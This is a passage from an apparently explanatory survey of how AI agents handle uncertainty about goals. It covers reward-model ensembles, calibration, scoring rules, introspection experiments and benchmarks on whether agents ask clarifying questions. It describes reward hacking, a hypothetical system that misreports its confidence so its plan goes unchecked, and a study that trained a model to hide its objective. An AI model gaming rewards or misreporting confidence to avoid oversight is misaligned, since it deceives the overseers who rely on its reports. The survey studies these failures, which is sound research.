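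Kosoy (2024) had proved bounds of this kind in *Imprecise Multi-Armed Bandits* for a simpler problem, in which the agent repeatedly picks from a fixed range of options. Appel and Kosoy extended the theory to tasks with several steps per attempt. For tasks with a limited number of states, their bound on regret over T attempts grows roughly as T^(1/2), while the best earlier bound grew as T^(2/3). Ignoring other factors, the new bound is 1,000 for a million attempts and the earlier one is 10,000. However, their algorithm is not computationally efficient.

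Partial hypotheses don't always make learning possible. In *Ambiguous Online Learning*, Kosoy (2025) studies a learner that may predict several labels at once. A prediction counts as correct if it includes the right label and no label that the true hypothesis rules out. Depending on the class of hypotheses, the lowest limit on mistakes that a learner can guarantee over N rounds is constant, about √N, or N, where a limit of N means the learner may be wrong every round.

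In the latest result, *On the Computational Tractability of Robust Bandits*, Kosoy and Pathak (2026) found a case in which a learner can keep its regret to roughly √T in polynomial time. Rewards must be linear, and each hypothesis must consist of linear equations relating the chosen option to the average outcome. The options and the outcomes must each fill a ball, such as a disc or a solid sphere. Kosoy and Pathak also show that several small generalisations of this case are NP-hard, so they probably have no efficient algorithm.

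A simpler version of the learner, with regret of roughly T^(2/3), shows how it explores. The learner keeps a guess about which average outcomes are possible for each option. It picks the option whose worst guessed outcome is best, tries it many times, and expands the guess if the average result falls outside it. The guess starts too small, so the learner underestimates how bad the worst case can be. This makes it optimistic about which hypothesis is true, even though it is pessimistic about what nature will do under any given hypothesis.

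This optimism is harmless when a bad choice affects only one round, but it would be reckless in the world of Heaven and Hell, where a single try can be fatal. *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (2026) claims an advantage in worst-case performance, the criterion that maxmin optimises. However, doing well against the worst environment in a set is different from avoiding irreversible mistakes while learning which set is right.

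### Inverse reward design

The earlier methods have the agent plan for the worst world or copy a mentor. *Inverse Reward Design* (2017) applies similar caution to the goal itself. In its example, a designer, Alice, writes a reward function for a robot, Rob, and tests it in a small grid world with dirt, grass and a target. She wants Rob to reach the target quickly and stay off the grass. Rob then moves to a world that also contains lava, which Alice had not thought about when she wrote the reward function.

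A robot that takes Alice's reward function literally may walk across the lava. Rob instead treats it as evidence of what Alice wants, given the world she had in mind. He gives high probability to any reward function that would have made hers a sensible choice in that world. Because that world had no lava, these functions assign similar rewards to dirt and grass but different rewards to lava. Rob makes a risk-averse plan that takes these functions into account.

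Suppose reaching the target adds 10 to the reward and each step subtracts 1. A direct route takes four steps, two of them over lava, and a detour over dirt takes eight. Rob considers three possible values for a step on lava, not counting the 1 subtracted for every step.

| Route | Lava worth −5 | Lava worth 0 | Lava worth 5 | Average | Lowest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct | −4 | 6 | 16 | 6 | −4 |
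| Detour | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |

Rob would take the direct route if he maximised the average, but maximising the lowest value sends him around the lava. In the 2017 paper's experiments, this combination led Rob to avoid the lava even when he had no built-in category for it and had to work from raw observations.

*Risk-averse Batch Active Inverse Reward Design* (2023) describes several ways to calculate the cautious plan. Rob can take the lowest reward separately for each state or for a whole route, or he can measure each reward against a baseline. The choice matters because adding 100 to every value in a reward function doesn't change which route scores highest, but it can change which function gives the lowest value. In the shared drive example, the baseline was leaving the files alone, since that was worth 0 under both of the firm's possible wishes.

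Rob avoids lava because it is unfamiliar, not because he knows it is dangerous, so he would make the same detour around a harmless wooden floor. If Alice were nearby, asking her about the floor might save him four steps, but planning for the worst reward function does not by itself give him a way to ask.

### Ensembles of reward models

Developers of language models face a similar problem on a much larger scale. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare answers, a reward model learns to predict which ones they prefer, and the language model learns to produce answers that score well. The reward model makes errors, and the language model can learn to exploit them, which researchers call reward hacking or overoptimisation. To measure it, they can replace the people with a fixed "gold-standard" reward model, train a second reward model on its judgements, and check whether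 answers that score better on the second model also score better on the gold-standard one.

Coste and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, proposed training several reward models, called an ensemble, and combining their scores in one of three ways. The first uses the average score, and the second uses the lowest. The third takes the average and subtracts a penalty equal to the variance of the scores times a coefficient λ.

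Suppose three reward models give answer A scores of 9, 2 and 3, and all give answer B a 4. A has the higher average, 4.67 against 4, only because one model gave it a 9. If that model is wrong, training on the average will still push the language model towards A. Scoring by the lowest value puts B ahead, 4 to 2, and so does the penalised average if λ is above 0.07.

Using the lowest score is maxmin with reward models in place of priors. Coste and colleagues note that it protects against overestimation as long as at least one model in the ensemble does not overestimate the answer. The penalised average uses every model's score, but it penalises all disagreement. If three models score one answer 6, 6 and 10 and another 5, 5 and 5, the first answer is better according to every model. Yet with λ = 1, the first gets 7.33 − 3.56 = 3.78 and the second gets 5. Maxmin never ranks an answer below one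 that every model scores lower, and maximality would rule out the second answer.

Eisenstein, Nagpal and Agarwal (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, tested ensembles of reward models both in training and in choosing among finished answers. They found that reward models trained on the same data can disagree so much that improving the score on one doesn't improve it on another. Ensembles did better than single reward models. They worked better when their members started from different random seeds in pretraining, the long first stage of learning from text, than when the seeds differed only in later fine-tuning.

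Neither kind of ensemble eliminated reward hacking. Eisenstein and colleagues describe several forms of it that survived because every model in the ensemble made similar errors. Suppose each of five models overrates 20% of bad answers. If their errors are independent, all five will overrate the same answer in only about 0.03% of cases. But if a shared flaw makes all five overrate the same 1% of bad answers, the ensemble will miss about ten in every 1,000. Training is likely to find those ten because it searches for answers that score well.

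Adding more models trained in the same way won't fix this. A maxmin agent treats the ensemble as its set of candidate goals, so if all the models share a flaw, the right goal is missing from the set. Carey's robot with the sign error failed for the same reason. Disagreement among the models is therefore useful evidence of a problem, but agreement is much weaker evidence that there isn't one.

Much of the later work tries to make ensembles more efficient. *Overcoming Reward Overoptimization via Adversarial Policy Optimization with Lightweight Uncertainty Estimation* (2024) aims to avoid the memory and computation that several large reward models require by adding a measure of uncertainty to a single trained model. *Scalable Ensembling For Mitigating Reward Overoptimisation* (2024) uses several reward functions that share an underlying network but have separate final layers, and scores each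 answer by the lowest of their rewards. Sharing a network saves a great deal of computation, but it seems likely to make shared errors more common, since every member scores the answer using the same features.

*UMM-RM* (2025) reviews evidence that diversity within an ensemble matters, including a comparison in which ensembles with small trainable additions inside the network resisted reward hacking better than ensembles that differed only in their final layers. It proposes training several specialised parts within one reward model and then merging them. Merging avoids the need to run several models, but it leaves a single score, so developers can no longer check whether the parts disagree.

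### Cautious policies that do not ask

All of these ensemble methods change which answers the language model learns to give. They use the reward models during training, and users normally receive only the language model. If the reward models disagreed about deleting old files, training on the lowest score would teach the assistant to leave them alone. When a firm later asks it to clear a drive, the assistant does what scored best in the worst case, without checking whether the reward models disagree or asking the owner.

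The assistant could learn to ask if asking scored well. Suppose one reward model scores deleting the files at 10 and another at −40, while both score leaving them alone at 0. If both score a clarifying question at 2, training on the lowest score will favour the question. If both score it at −1, perhaps because the people who compared answers preferred those that went ahead with the task, training will favour leaving the files alone. Making the ensemble more pessimistic won't change this, because both models give the same scores to asking and to leaving the files alone.

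Another problem arises if the reward models score one reply at a time. The score for asking a question then omits the value of what the assistant does after hearing the answer, unless the reward model has learned to predict that value or training continues through the owner's reply.

Cohen and Hutter's agent and Plaut's agent can ask for help because they consider handing over to a mentor as a separate option at every step. Developers could do something similar by keeping an ensemble running after training and sending a case to a human if any member scores the best available answer too low. The ensemble would then defer in some cases instead of just choosing cautiously, but this would not catch errors that all its members share.

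## Whether a learned system can report its own uncertainty

Cohen and Hutter's agent keeps an explicit list of world models, each with a probability, and uses those probabilities to decide when to defer. A language model contains no such list, and nobody specifies which goals to include or what probability to assign each one. Training adjusts billions of weights until the model's outputs score well. The arguments for deferring apply to such a system only if something in it amounts to a credence about the intended goal and that credence governs what the system does.

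### Four measures of a model's uncertainty

A language model writes in small pieces of text called tokens, and before each one it computes a probability for every token that could come next. If it gives 0.8 to "B" on a multiple-choice question, researchers often treat 0.8 as its confidence in B. After pretraining alone, that number estimates how often such a passage continues with "B". On open questions, the probabilities also depend on wording, so a model that always names Paris as the capital of France may still divide its probability between "Paris" and "It's Paris".

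When the next tokens form an action, their probability measures how likely the system is to take that action. If the shared-drive assistant gives a probability of 0.9 to the command that deletes the old files, it would issue that command in about nine runs out of ten. An expected utility maximiser would delete the files every time its credence that the firm wants them gone was above 0.8, so the command would have a probability of 1 whether that credence was 0.81 or 0.99.

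Developers can also ask the model how sure it is. The model generates its stated confidence the same way it generates any other text, so a reply of "80%" depends on how people in the training data talk about confidence and on which replies training rewarded. The number may still match how often the model is right, but only experiments can show that.

Another method is to ask the same question several times and see whether the answers agree. *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy* (Farquhar, Kossen, Kuhn and Gal, 2024) groups sampled answers by meaning and calculates the entropy of the groups, which is higher when the answers are more evenly spread over different meanings. Across 30 combinations of models and tasks, a randomly chosen wrong answer had a higher entropy than a randomly chosen right one about 79% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. But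 agreement measures only how stable the answers are. A model that has learned a mistake will repeat it in every sample, just as reward models with a shared flaw all overrate the same answer.

Finally, researchers can train a probe, a small classifier that uses the model's internal activations to predict something, such as whether the next answer will be correct. Training a probe requires labelled examples. A probe can show that the activations contain some information, but the model may not use that information when it acts.

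None of these numbers is, as it stands, a credence about the intended goal. Such a credence would have to be about what the firm wants, which may differ from what text usually comes next or what answer a grader would accept. It would also have to affect the assistant's choices, so that a fall from 0.9 to 0.7 would make it stop deleting files even if nobody had asked for a number. A language model could state 70% and delete the files anyway, because training may have shaped its statements and its actions separately.

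### Rewarding an honest forecast

Developers could try to train a system to report its credences. If the credences are precise, a suitable reward already exists. Under the Brier rule, a forecaster who reports the probability *q* pays a penalty of (1 − *q*)² if the event happens and *q*² if it doesn't. A forecaster whose credence is *p* expects a penalty of

*p*(1 − *q*)² + (1 − *p*)*q*² = *p*(1 − *p*) + (*q* − *p*)²

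The report *q* affects only the last term, which is smallest when *q* = *p*. With a credence of 0.7, the expected penalty is 0.21 for reporting 0.7 and 0.25 for reporting 0.9. Statisticians call a rule strictly proper if the honest report always has a lower expected penalty than any other.

Even this result assumes that the forecaster cares only about the penalty. *IP Scoring Rules* (Konek 2019) illustrates a point of Leonard Savage's with someone who has £3 and whose utility is the logarithm of their money. Their credences in three possibilities are 0.1, 0.2 and 0.7. If they must pay Brier penalties from their own money, they will report 0.136, 0.243 and 0.621, because more even reports protect them from a large loss.

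Imprecise credences are much harder to reward. In *Forecasting with Imprecise Probabilities*, Seidenfeld, Schervish and Kadane (2012) proved that a strictly proper rule for lower and upper probabilities cannot both give its penalties as real numbers and be continuous, meaning that a small change in the report makes only a small change in the penalty.

The difficulty appears with a single proposition, such as "the firm wants these files gone". An interval has two endpoints but a penalty is one number, so a continuous rule must give some two intervals the same penalty if the proposition is true. If the proposition is false, the penalty for one of these intervals is no higher than the penalty for the other. An agent whose honest report is the second interval can therefore report the first instead without ever doing worse.

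Singh, Chau and Muandet (2025), in *Truthful Elicitation of Imprecise Forecasts*, prove a related result that doesn't depend on continuity. They show that a proper scoring rule for imprecise forecasts must score all reports alike. They call a rule proper if the honest report has at least as high an expected score as any other under every prior in the agent's set. A completely ignorant agent has every distribution in its set, so its honest report must score at least as well as any other, whatever the outcome. Any other agent could therefore claim complete ignorance and never do worse. The rule can keep that agent honest only by giving both reports the same score. A system trained under such a rule would have no reason to prefer one report to another.

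An ordinary Brier penalty doesn't solve the problem either. Suppose the assistant's credence that the firm wants the files gone ranges from 0.6 to 0.95, and it must use maxmin to choose a single number to report. It will report 0.6, because that number has the smallest worst-case expected penalty, 0.24. A reader of the report would think the assistant had a single precise credence of 0.6.

### What to give up

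In *Scoring imprecise credences*, Mayo-Wilson and Wheeler generalise the impossibility theorem and consider which of its assumptions to drop. Dropping continuity would require a measure that jumps almost everywhere, which they find hard to justify. Allowing some beliefs an infinite penalty does not avoid the theorem. They recommend requiring a rational agent to regard its own belief state as acceptable, but not as the only acceptable one.

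This leaves many measures, but under a few further plausible conditions every one of them scores an interval as if it were a single number inside the interval. If that number is the midpoint, which is the simplest choice, an agent that reports the interval from 0 to 1 always gets the same score as an agent that reports exactly 0.5. Mayo-Wilson and Wheeler accept this because they think the case for imprecise credences rests on the quality of the evidence, not accuracy. They also admit that such a measure is useless to an experimenter who wants to find out what someone believes.

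The rule would be just as useless for training, because it can give the same score to credences that lead to different decisions. If it scores midpoints, an interval from 0.7 to 0.95 scores the same as a credence of exactly 0.825. An assistant with the precise credence would delete the files, because the expected value of deleting them is 0.825 × 10 − 0.175 × 40 = 1.25. A maxmin assistant with the interval would leave them alone, because the lowest expected value of deleting them is −5.

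Konek draws a different lesson from the theorem. He thinks a good rule should make some imprecise states worse than others whatever happens, because people may reasonably differ in how they balance avoiding error against pinning down the truth. For an interval from *x* to *y*, using Brier penalties, his rule gives

- if the proposition is true: *w*(1 − *y*)² + (1 − *w*)(1 − *x*)²
- if it is false: *wx*² + (1 − *w*)*y*²

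The weight *w* applies to the most accurate number in the interval, so a high *w* rewards an agent for not ruling out the truth. The remaining weight applies to the least accurate number and penalises a vague report. If *w* is 0.5 or less, every genuine interval loses to some other report. If *w* is 0.7, the undominated intervals, those that no other report beats, include 0.1 to 0.377, 0.3 to 0.7 and 0.6 to 0.891. Every interval is undominated for some value of *w*.

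When *w* is 0.7, the assistant whose credence runs from 0.6 to 0.95 can lower its penalty by reporting 0.63 to 0.90 instead. The penalty falls from 0.0498 to 0.0481 if the firm wants the files gone, and from 0.5228 to 0.5208 if it doesn't. At a *w* of about 0.78, no other report would do better than the honest one in both cases. But a developer who doesn't yet know the interval cannot tell what value of *w* to use.

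Konek answers that precise rules also have to suit the forecaster, as the £3 example shows, and that experimenters can use other methods to learn about an agent before choosing a rule. This seems reasonable for a human expert but is less helpful for a learned system, because those methods infer beliefs from the system's choices, which training also shapes.

*Evaluating Imprecise Forecasts* (Konek, 2023) questions whether honest reports should always be the aim. An excessively nervous forecaster may give intervals that are too wide to use, and a scoring rule that encourages narrower ones could extract more information. Public health officials might instead want experts to report as if they feared error more than they do. Seidenfeld and colleagues found a strictly proper rule for forecasts of a single event, which scores them on several criteria in order of priority. Konek points out that training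 a neural network with standard software requires a single penalty that changes smoothly, so developers have a practical reason to accept rules that are not strictly proper.

His example of such a rule is the one the Delphi group used during the COVID-19 pandemic to score interval forecasts of cases and deaths. The penalty was the width of the interval plus a multiple of the distance by which the outcome fell outside it. With a multiple of 10, a forecast of 100 to 150 cases followed by 160 cases receives a penalty of 50 + 10 × 10 = 150. The rule encouraged modellers to report the central part of a predictive distribution. This is useful, but a forecaster with one precise distribution can also supply such an interval, so its width need not reflect imprecise credences.

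Singh and colleagues get around the impossibility by involving the person who will use the forecast. She tells the forecaster how she might combine the priors in the reported set, picks one of these methods at random after receiving the report, and acts on the result. The forecaster gets a share of her utility. Suppose each method takes a weighted average of the two endpoints, and any weights could come up. With weights of 1/4 and 3/4, the interval from 0.6 to 0.95 becomes 0.8625. A different interval could also give 0.8625 with those weights, but only the forecaster's true interval gives the right number for every pair of weights. Honest reporting is then strictly best, provided that each distribution has its own best action.

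This result holds only if the forecaster judges its own prospects with the weights that the decision-maker draws. A forecaster that kept using maxmin would still report exactly 0.6 under Brier penalties. Singh and colleagues leave applications in machine learning to future work.

### Learning how uncertain to be

Machine-learning researchers have met a version of the same obstacle in training *second-order* predictors, which give a probability distribution over possible probabilities. The spread of this distribution is meant to show the model's epistemic uncertainty, which comes from lack of knowledge. Aleatoric uncertainty is the randomness that would remain even if the model knew the true probabilities. Bengs, Hüllermeier and Waegeman (2023) argue in *On Second-Order Scoring Rules for Epistemic Uncertainty Quantification* that no loss function seems to reward a learner for representing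 its epistemic uncertainty faithfully.

A loss function compares a prediction with a single outcome. Suppose one learner knows that its coin is fair, and another knows only that its coin has either two heads or two tails, with equal probability. Both assign probability 0.5 to heads on the next toss. Any second-order report therefore has the same expected loss for both learners, so no loss function can make honest reporting the only best choice for both.

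Some common loss functions reward a learner for understating its uncertainty. If the loss is the Brier penalty averaged over the learner's distribution of possible probabilities, it equals the penalty for the distribution's mean plus the distribution's variance. The learner can therefore lower its loss by putting all the weight on the mean, which removes the variance. To counter this, developers often add a second penalty for departing from the widest possible distribution. Bengs and colleagues describe this as a countermeasure against overly narrow distributions, but developers choose the strength of the penalty, so the resulting spread depends partly on their choice.

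Two tosses of the same coin would help, because a coin with two heads or two tails always gives matching results, while a fair coin does so only half the time. A developer who observed many outcomes from the same situation could therefore check some claims about epistemic uncertainty. But an assistant usually gets one request from a particular owner about a particular drive. The problem remains open. *Can we trust our models?* (2026), a paper on the calibration of second-order classifiers, cites a February 2026 position paper in which Jiménez, Jürgens and Waegeman call methods for estimating epistemic uncertainty "fundamentally incomplete".

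### Grading that teaches guessing

A system can be useful without reporting an interval if it says "I don't know" at the right times. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum, Vempala and Zhang, 2025) argues that the usual way of grading language models discourages even this. Most benchmarks give 1 point for a correct answer and 0 for anything else. A model that is right with probability *p* scores *p* points on average if it answers and 0 if it abstains, so it does best by always guessing. Developers who select models by such scores will favour the ones that guess.

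They propose telling the model a confidence threshold *t* and subtracting *t*/(1 − *t*) points for a wrong answer. Answering is then worth

*p* − (1 − *p*) × *t*/(1 − *t*)

which is positive exactly when *p* is above *t*. With a threshold of 0.8, a mistake loses 4 points. The shared drive has the same structure, since deleting the wrong files loses four times as much as deleting the right ones gains.

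OpenAI's 2025 post about the paper compared two of its models on SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions. The older model, o4-mini, abstained on 1% of the questions, answered 24% correctly and got 75% wrong. The newer gpt-5-thinking-mini abstained on 52%, answered 22% correctly and got 26% wrong. On accuracy alone, the older model does slightly better, despite making almost three times as many errors. If each correct answer earned 1 point and each error lost 4, the older model would score −276 per 100 questions and the newer one −82. A model that always abstained would score 0, so even the newer model was far from knowing when to answer under that penalty.

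The impossibility theorems don't apply to Kalai and colleagues' proposal because it only involves checking whether a precise probability exceeds a threshold. It still requires someone to know which answers are correct.

### Evidence on calibration

Researchers often measure calibration by grouping answers with similar confidence and comparing each group's average confidence with its share of right answers. The average gap, weighted by group size, is the expected calibration error. If a model gives 100 answers at 90% confidence and 70 are right, the gap is 0.20. A model can have a low error even when its confidence is not useful for deciding when to defer. For example, a model that assigns 60% confidence to every answer and is right 60% of the time has an error of 0, but its confidence doesn't indicate which answers to check.

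Early results were encouraging for models that had only been pretrained. In *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, Kadavath, Conerly, Askell and colleagues (2022) tested models with up to 52 billion parameters. The largest were well calibrated on multiple-choice questions in a suitable format. The researchers also trained models to predict, before answering, whether they knew the answer. These predictions partly generalized to new kinds of questions, but were less well calibrated on them.

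Preference training can damage calibration. OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) shows that expected calibration error on part of MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many subjects, rose from 0.007 after pretraining to 0.074 after later training that used human feedback. One likely reason is that a model earns more reward by always giving the answer most likely to be right. If one of two answers is right with probability 0.8, a model that always gives it is right 80% of the time, while a model that gives each answer as often as it is right would be right only 0.8² + 0.2² = 68% of the time. Training for reward therefore pushes the token probability of the likelier answer towards 1, even though its chance of being right is still 0.8.

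The information may survive this change. Kadavath and colleagues largely repaired the calibration of a model trained on human feedback by dividing the scores from which it computes its token probabilities by 2.5. In a choice between two answers, this turns a probability of 99% into about 86%. Tian, Mitchell and colleagues (2023) found in *Just Ask for Calibration* that the confidence such models stated in words was often better calibrated than their token probabilities. On three sets of factual questions, using stated confidence often halved the calibration error.

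Models' stated confidence is much less reliable on very hard questions. *Humanity's Last Exam* (Phan, Gatti, Han and colleagues, 2025) asked models expert-level questions and had them rate their confidence in each answer from 0 to 100%. GPT-4o answered about 3% correctly, with a calibration error of around 90 percentage points. The test included only questions that leading models at the time had failed, which makes overconfidence look worse than it would on an ordinary sample, and newer models answer many more of them correctly. The result is still relevant to deferring, because a system most needs to recognise its ignorance on the questions it is likely to get wrong.

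Direct training can make a model's reports of its own uncertainty much more accurate. In *Beyond Binary Rewards*, Damani, Puri, Slocum and colleagues (2025) trained a model with 7 billion parameters to give an answer and a confidence *q*. Its reward was 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, minus the Brier penalty for *q*. For an answer that is right with probability *p*, the expected reward is highest when the model reports *q* = *p*. That reward is *p* − *p*(1 − *p*) = *p*², so the model also does best by choosing the answer most likely to be right. On questions that require combining facts from several documents, the calibration error was 0.03, compared with 0.37 for training on correctness alone, and accuracy was almost the same. This is good evidence that a learned system can report a precise probability when training rewards it for doing so and an answer key exists.

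### Experiments on introspection

A system can be well calibrated without observing its own state. A model could learn that questions about obscure dates are hard and lower its confidence on them, just as an outside observer could. Researchers have therefore looked for reports that depend on information only the model has access to.

Binder, Chua, Korbak and colleagues (2024), in *Looking Inward*, trained language models to predict their own behaviour in hypothetical situations, such as which of two options they would choose. Llama 3 70B predicted its own behaviour correctly 48.5% of the time, while GPT-4o, a more capable model trained on the same record of Llama's behaviour, did so only 31.8% of the time. This suggests that Llama used information about itself that was missing from the record. It had this advantage only on simple tasks, not on more complex ones.

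*Tell me about yourself* (Betley, Bao, Soto and colleagues, 2025) comes closer to the question of goals. The researchers trained GPT-4o on examples of risky economic choices without labelling them as risky, and the model afterwards described itself as risk-seeking. Another model, trained without any explanation to write insecure code, reported that its code was insecure. A learned system can therefore sometimes describe a tendency that nobody has described to it. The researchers could check these reports because they had trained each tendency into the model.

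In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, Lindsey (2025) recorded the pattern of internal activations that a concept produces, added it to the model's activations during an unrelated conversation, and asked the model whether it noticed an injected thought. With the best settings, Claude Opus 4.1 detected and named the concept in about 20% of trials. It sometimes reported an injection before it had written anything related to the concept, so in those trials it could not have inferred the injection from its own text. This shows that some reports depend on internal states, but a failure rate of about 80% is far too high for an overseer who needs to know each time the assistant is unsure.

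These experiments concern predicted choices, trained habits and inserted concepts. A model could succeed at all of them and still have no credence about what its user wants, or have one that never affects its actions.

### Why goals are harder than facts

The successful methods for training calibration need many questions with known answers, such as dates, but often nobody has recorded what a firm meant by "old files". Developers could ask the owner afterwards whether the assistant did the right thing and score its forecast against her reply, but this would teach it to forecast her reply. If she doesn't notice for a year that a contract is missing, the assistant's forecasts of her approval can be perfectly calibrated even though it was wrong about what she wanted.

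Several goals may also fit the same training data. Suppose an assistant has cleared 1,000 drives on which every old file was useless. The goal of removing what the firm no longer needs and the goal of freeing as much space as possible would have led to the same actions every time. If both predict the training data equally well, Bayes' rule leaves their relative probabilities unchanged, however many more such drives the assistant sees. The two goals lead to different actions only when a drive holds old files that the firm still needs.

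Training might produce a system that remains uncertain between these goals, or one that pursues only free space. The second system could report 99% confidence that deleting the contracts is best, and it would be right by its own standard. Its confidence reports would also have passed every calibration test on the first 1,000 drives.

A system can also know what people want without pursuing it. The assistant might correctly predict that the owner would object to losing her contracts, and delete them anyway because its goal is to free up space. The robot in the off-switch game defers because it aims to maximise the human's utility. Without that aim, it would have no reason to defer, even if its forecast of her wishes were perfectly calibrated.

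A system with the wrong goal may have a reason to misreport its uncertainty. Suppose its credence that the owner would approve its plan is 0.6, but it reports 0.99 so that nobody checks the plan. Under the Brier rule, this adds 0.39², or about 0.15, to its expected penalty. If avoiding the check is worth more than that to the system, the penalty will not prevent the misreport.

Marks, Treutlein, Bricken and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing language models for hidden objectives*, showed that training can make what a model says about its aims differ from what it does. They trained a language model to exploit known flaws in reward models and not to reveal this objective when asked. Four teams who didn't know the objective then investigated the model. Three uncovered it using the model's training data or internal activations as well as its answers, while the fourth, which could only talk to the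 model, did not.

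## Whether language-model agents ask when the goal is unclear

A model's stated aims can differ from its behaviour, so researchers also test agents by withholding part of a task and observing whether they ask, guess or stop. The shared-drive assistant could fail such a test in three ways. It might not notice that "old files" is unclear, it might notice but delete the files it thinks the owner means, or it might ask about files the owner has already described. The difference between the first two failures matters to designers because reducing the burden of asking may lead an agent to ask instead of guess, but only if it notices that something is unclear.

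### Coding tasks with missing details

*Ambig-SWE* (Vijayvargiya, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) used 500 real bug reports and requests from Python projects, each with tests that check a solution. GPT-4o rewrote every report as a short summary without the details a programmer would need. The agents received the full report, the summary alone, or the summary and access to a simulated user. GPT-4o also played this user, who had the full report and could answer questions.

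One experiment measured whether the answers help. The prompt told six models that details were missing and required them to ask. All six solved significantly more tasks than they did with the summary alone, by up to 74%. Claude Sonnet 4 reached 89% of the success rate it had with the full report, and Llama 3.1 70B reached 54% of its own. Because the prompt required questions, the result doesn't show that the models would have asked on their own.

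Another experiment gave the agents either a full report or a summary and let them choose whether to ask questions. The neutral prompt allowed questions if anything was unclear, and the strong prompt said that success depended on having all the details. In the table, a miss means that the agent received a summary and asked nothing, and a needless question is any question about a full report.

| Model | Misses, neutral prompt | Needless questions, neutral prompt | Misses, strong prompt | Needless questions, strong prompt |
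|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 44% | 8% | 18% | 3% |
| Claude Sonnet 3.5 | 81% | 0% | 10% | 36% |
| Claude Haiku 3.5 | 97% | 0% | 66% | 6% |
| Deepseek-v2 | 31% | 30% | 94% | 4% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 57% | 46% | 6% | 93% |
| Qwen 3 Coder | 100% | 0% | 100% | 0% |

Under the strong prompt, Llama asked questions about 94% of the summaries and 93% of the full reports, so its questions were almost no guide to whether anything was missing. Qwen never asked. The experiment distinguishes asking too little from asking too much, but it can't show whether an agent that didn't ask failed to notice the missing information or chose to guess. It also counted only the first three turns.

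Qwen solved some tasks by guessing from what it already knew about software standards, and Vijayvargiya and colleagues suspect that the solutions may have been in some models' training data. Asking helped only if the agent used the answer. The two Sonnet models explored the code first and then asked roughly four questions, mostly about things they could not learn from the code. When Qwen had to ask, it asked roughly six questions, and after the user told it which files to change, it searched for them again. Real users would probably be less cooperative than the simulated one.

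Edwards and Schuster (2026), in *Ask or Assume?*, used one agent to spot missing details while another edited the code. On a similar set of tasks with details removed, this pair solved 69.4% using Claude Sonnet 4.5, compared with 61.2% for a single agent. According to further figures from the paper, reported in the blog post *When Coding Agents Should Ask Instead of Guess* (2026), Claude solved 54.8% of the tasks when it could not ask and 70.4% when it had all the details from the start.

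The pair asked about 68.8% of the tasks. It solved about 77% of the others, almost exactly the same share as the agent that could not ask. These figures imply that on the tasks the pair asked about, it solved 66%, while the agent that could not ask solved only about 44%. So the pair mostly asked when asking could help. A pair built the same way with the model Kimi K2.6 also solved 69.4% of the tasks, but asked more than three times as many questions.

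Later work is less favourable. *CONTRA* (2026) reports that both simple prompting and Edwards and Schuster's method often fail to ask necessary questions. Its comparison used a different benchmark and newer models, including GPT-5.5 and Grok 4.5. But the paper also proposes a rival method, which scored highest.

### Gaps that appear during the work

If tests check only the final code, an agent can pass with a lucky guess. For *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)*, Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues (2026) therefore built 300 software and database tasks that an agent can hardly ever pass by guessing. In each task, three to five pieces of information are missing, ambiguous or contradictory. In one, the agent must find the number of "quick pit stops" in a racing database without being told how quick they must be. The researchers kept a task only if their reference models passed it no more than 5%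 of the time without help.

Many of the gaps become apparent only after the agent starts work. On the database tasks, Claude Opus 4.6 asked about 61% of the gaps when it could explore the database, but only 11% with only the task description. An agent that asks all its questions before exploring will therefore miss most of the gaps.

Trinh and colleagues measure recall, the share of gaps the agent asks about, and precision, the share of its questions that address a gap. Their main score is the harmonic mean of the two. An agent that finds four of five gaps by asking 50 questions, four of them relevant, has a recall of 80% and a precision of 8%, so it scores 14.5%. If a test doesn't penalize unnecessary questions, an agent that asks constantly can look ideal. *SovereignPA-Bench* (2026), a test of personal assistants that book and buy things, acknowledges that an agent could succeed at every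 task in it by asking before each step, though it would interrupt the user several times per task.

The next table gives the results on the database tasks. An agent passed if at least one of three attempts succeeded.

| Model | Passed with full information | Passed when it could ask | Recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 86.0% | 5.3% | 14.0% | 55.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | 86.0% | 17.3% | 22.7% | 54.3% |
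| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 88.7% | 35.3% | 59.2% | 35.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 90.7% | 39.3% | 61.2% | 54.3% |

On the software tasks, none of the four agents passed more than 10% when it had to decide whether to ask. The fall in pass rates somewhat exaggerates how badly the agents judged whether to ask, because passing a task requires the answer to every gap. An agent that independently finds each of four gaps with a probability of 0.61 will find all four only 14% of the time.

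Trinh and colleagues also analysed more than 3,600 records of failed attempts. Some agents were confident in wrong beliefs and didn't notice a gap in what they knew. Others recognised their uncertainty but made the error anyway, and others asked broad, imprecise questions. These records are better evidence than a count of questions for distinguishing agents that miss a gap from agents that notice it and guess. They are still incomplete, because an agent may notice a gap without writing about it.

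Training can improve this behaviour. When the researchers rewarded a 32-billion-parameter model for asking well, it asked better questions and passed more tasks, and training on one kind of task helped with the other. The software around a model matters too. Scale AI, the company behind the benchmark, ran five agent frameworks on its tasks in *HiL-Dynamics* and now treats knowing when to ask as a property of the whole system.

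### Consent and refusal

A coding agent usually needs to ask only for information, but a personal assistant may also need to ask for permission. *KnowU-Bench* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2026) tested 11 models on a simulated Android phone. The agent sees a log of what the user has done on the phone, but not the profile of preferences given to the simulated user, which is again played by GPT-4o. The instructions are explicit in 42 tasks and vague in 86, such as "order lunch for me today". Another 64 tasks have no instruction, and the agent must decide whether to act, propose something or stay silent.

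Claude Sonnet 4.6 did best overall. It completed 94% of the easier explicit tasks and 71% of the harder ones, but only 44% of the vague ones. Chen and colleagues attributed 32 of its 48 failures on vague tasks to insufficient clarification. Claude asked an average of 0.4 questions per task. Seed 2.0 Pro asked about twice as many but completed fewer of the vague tasks. The researchers didn't compare the same model with and without questions, so it is unclear from these figures how much asking itself helped.

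With no instruction, Claude failed 20 times. In 12 cases it intervened when it should have stayed silent, and in four it stayed silent when it should have acted. Models that were good at avoiding one of these errors were not always good at avoiding the other. Qwen3.5-397B stayed silent in 74% of the cases that called for silence, but acted in only 32% of those that called for action.

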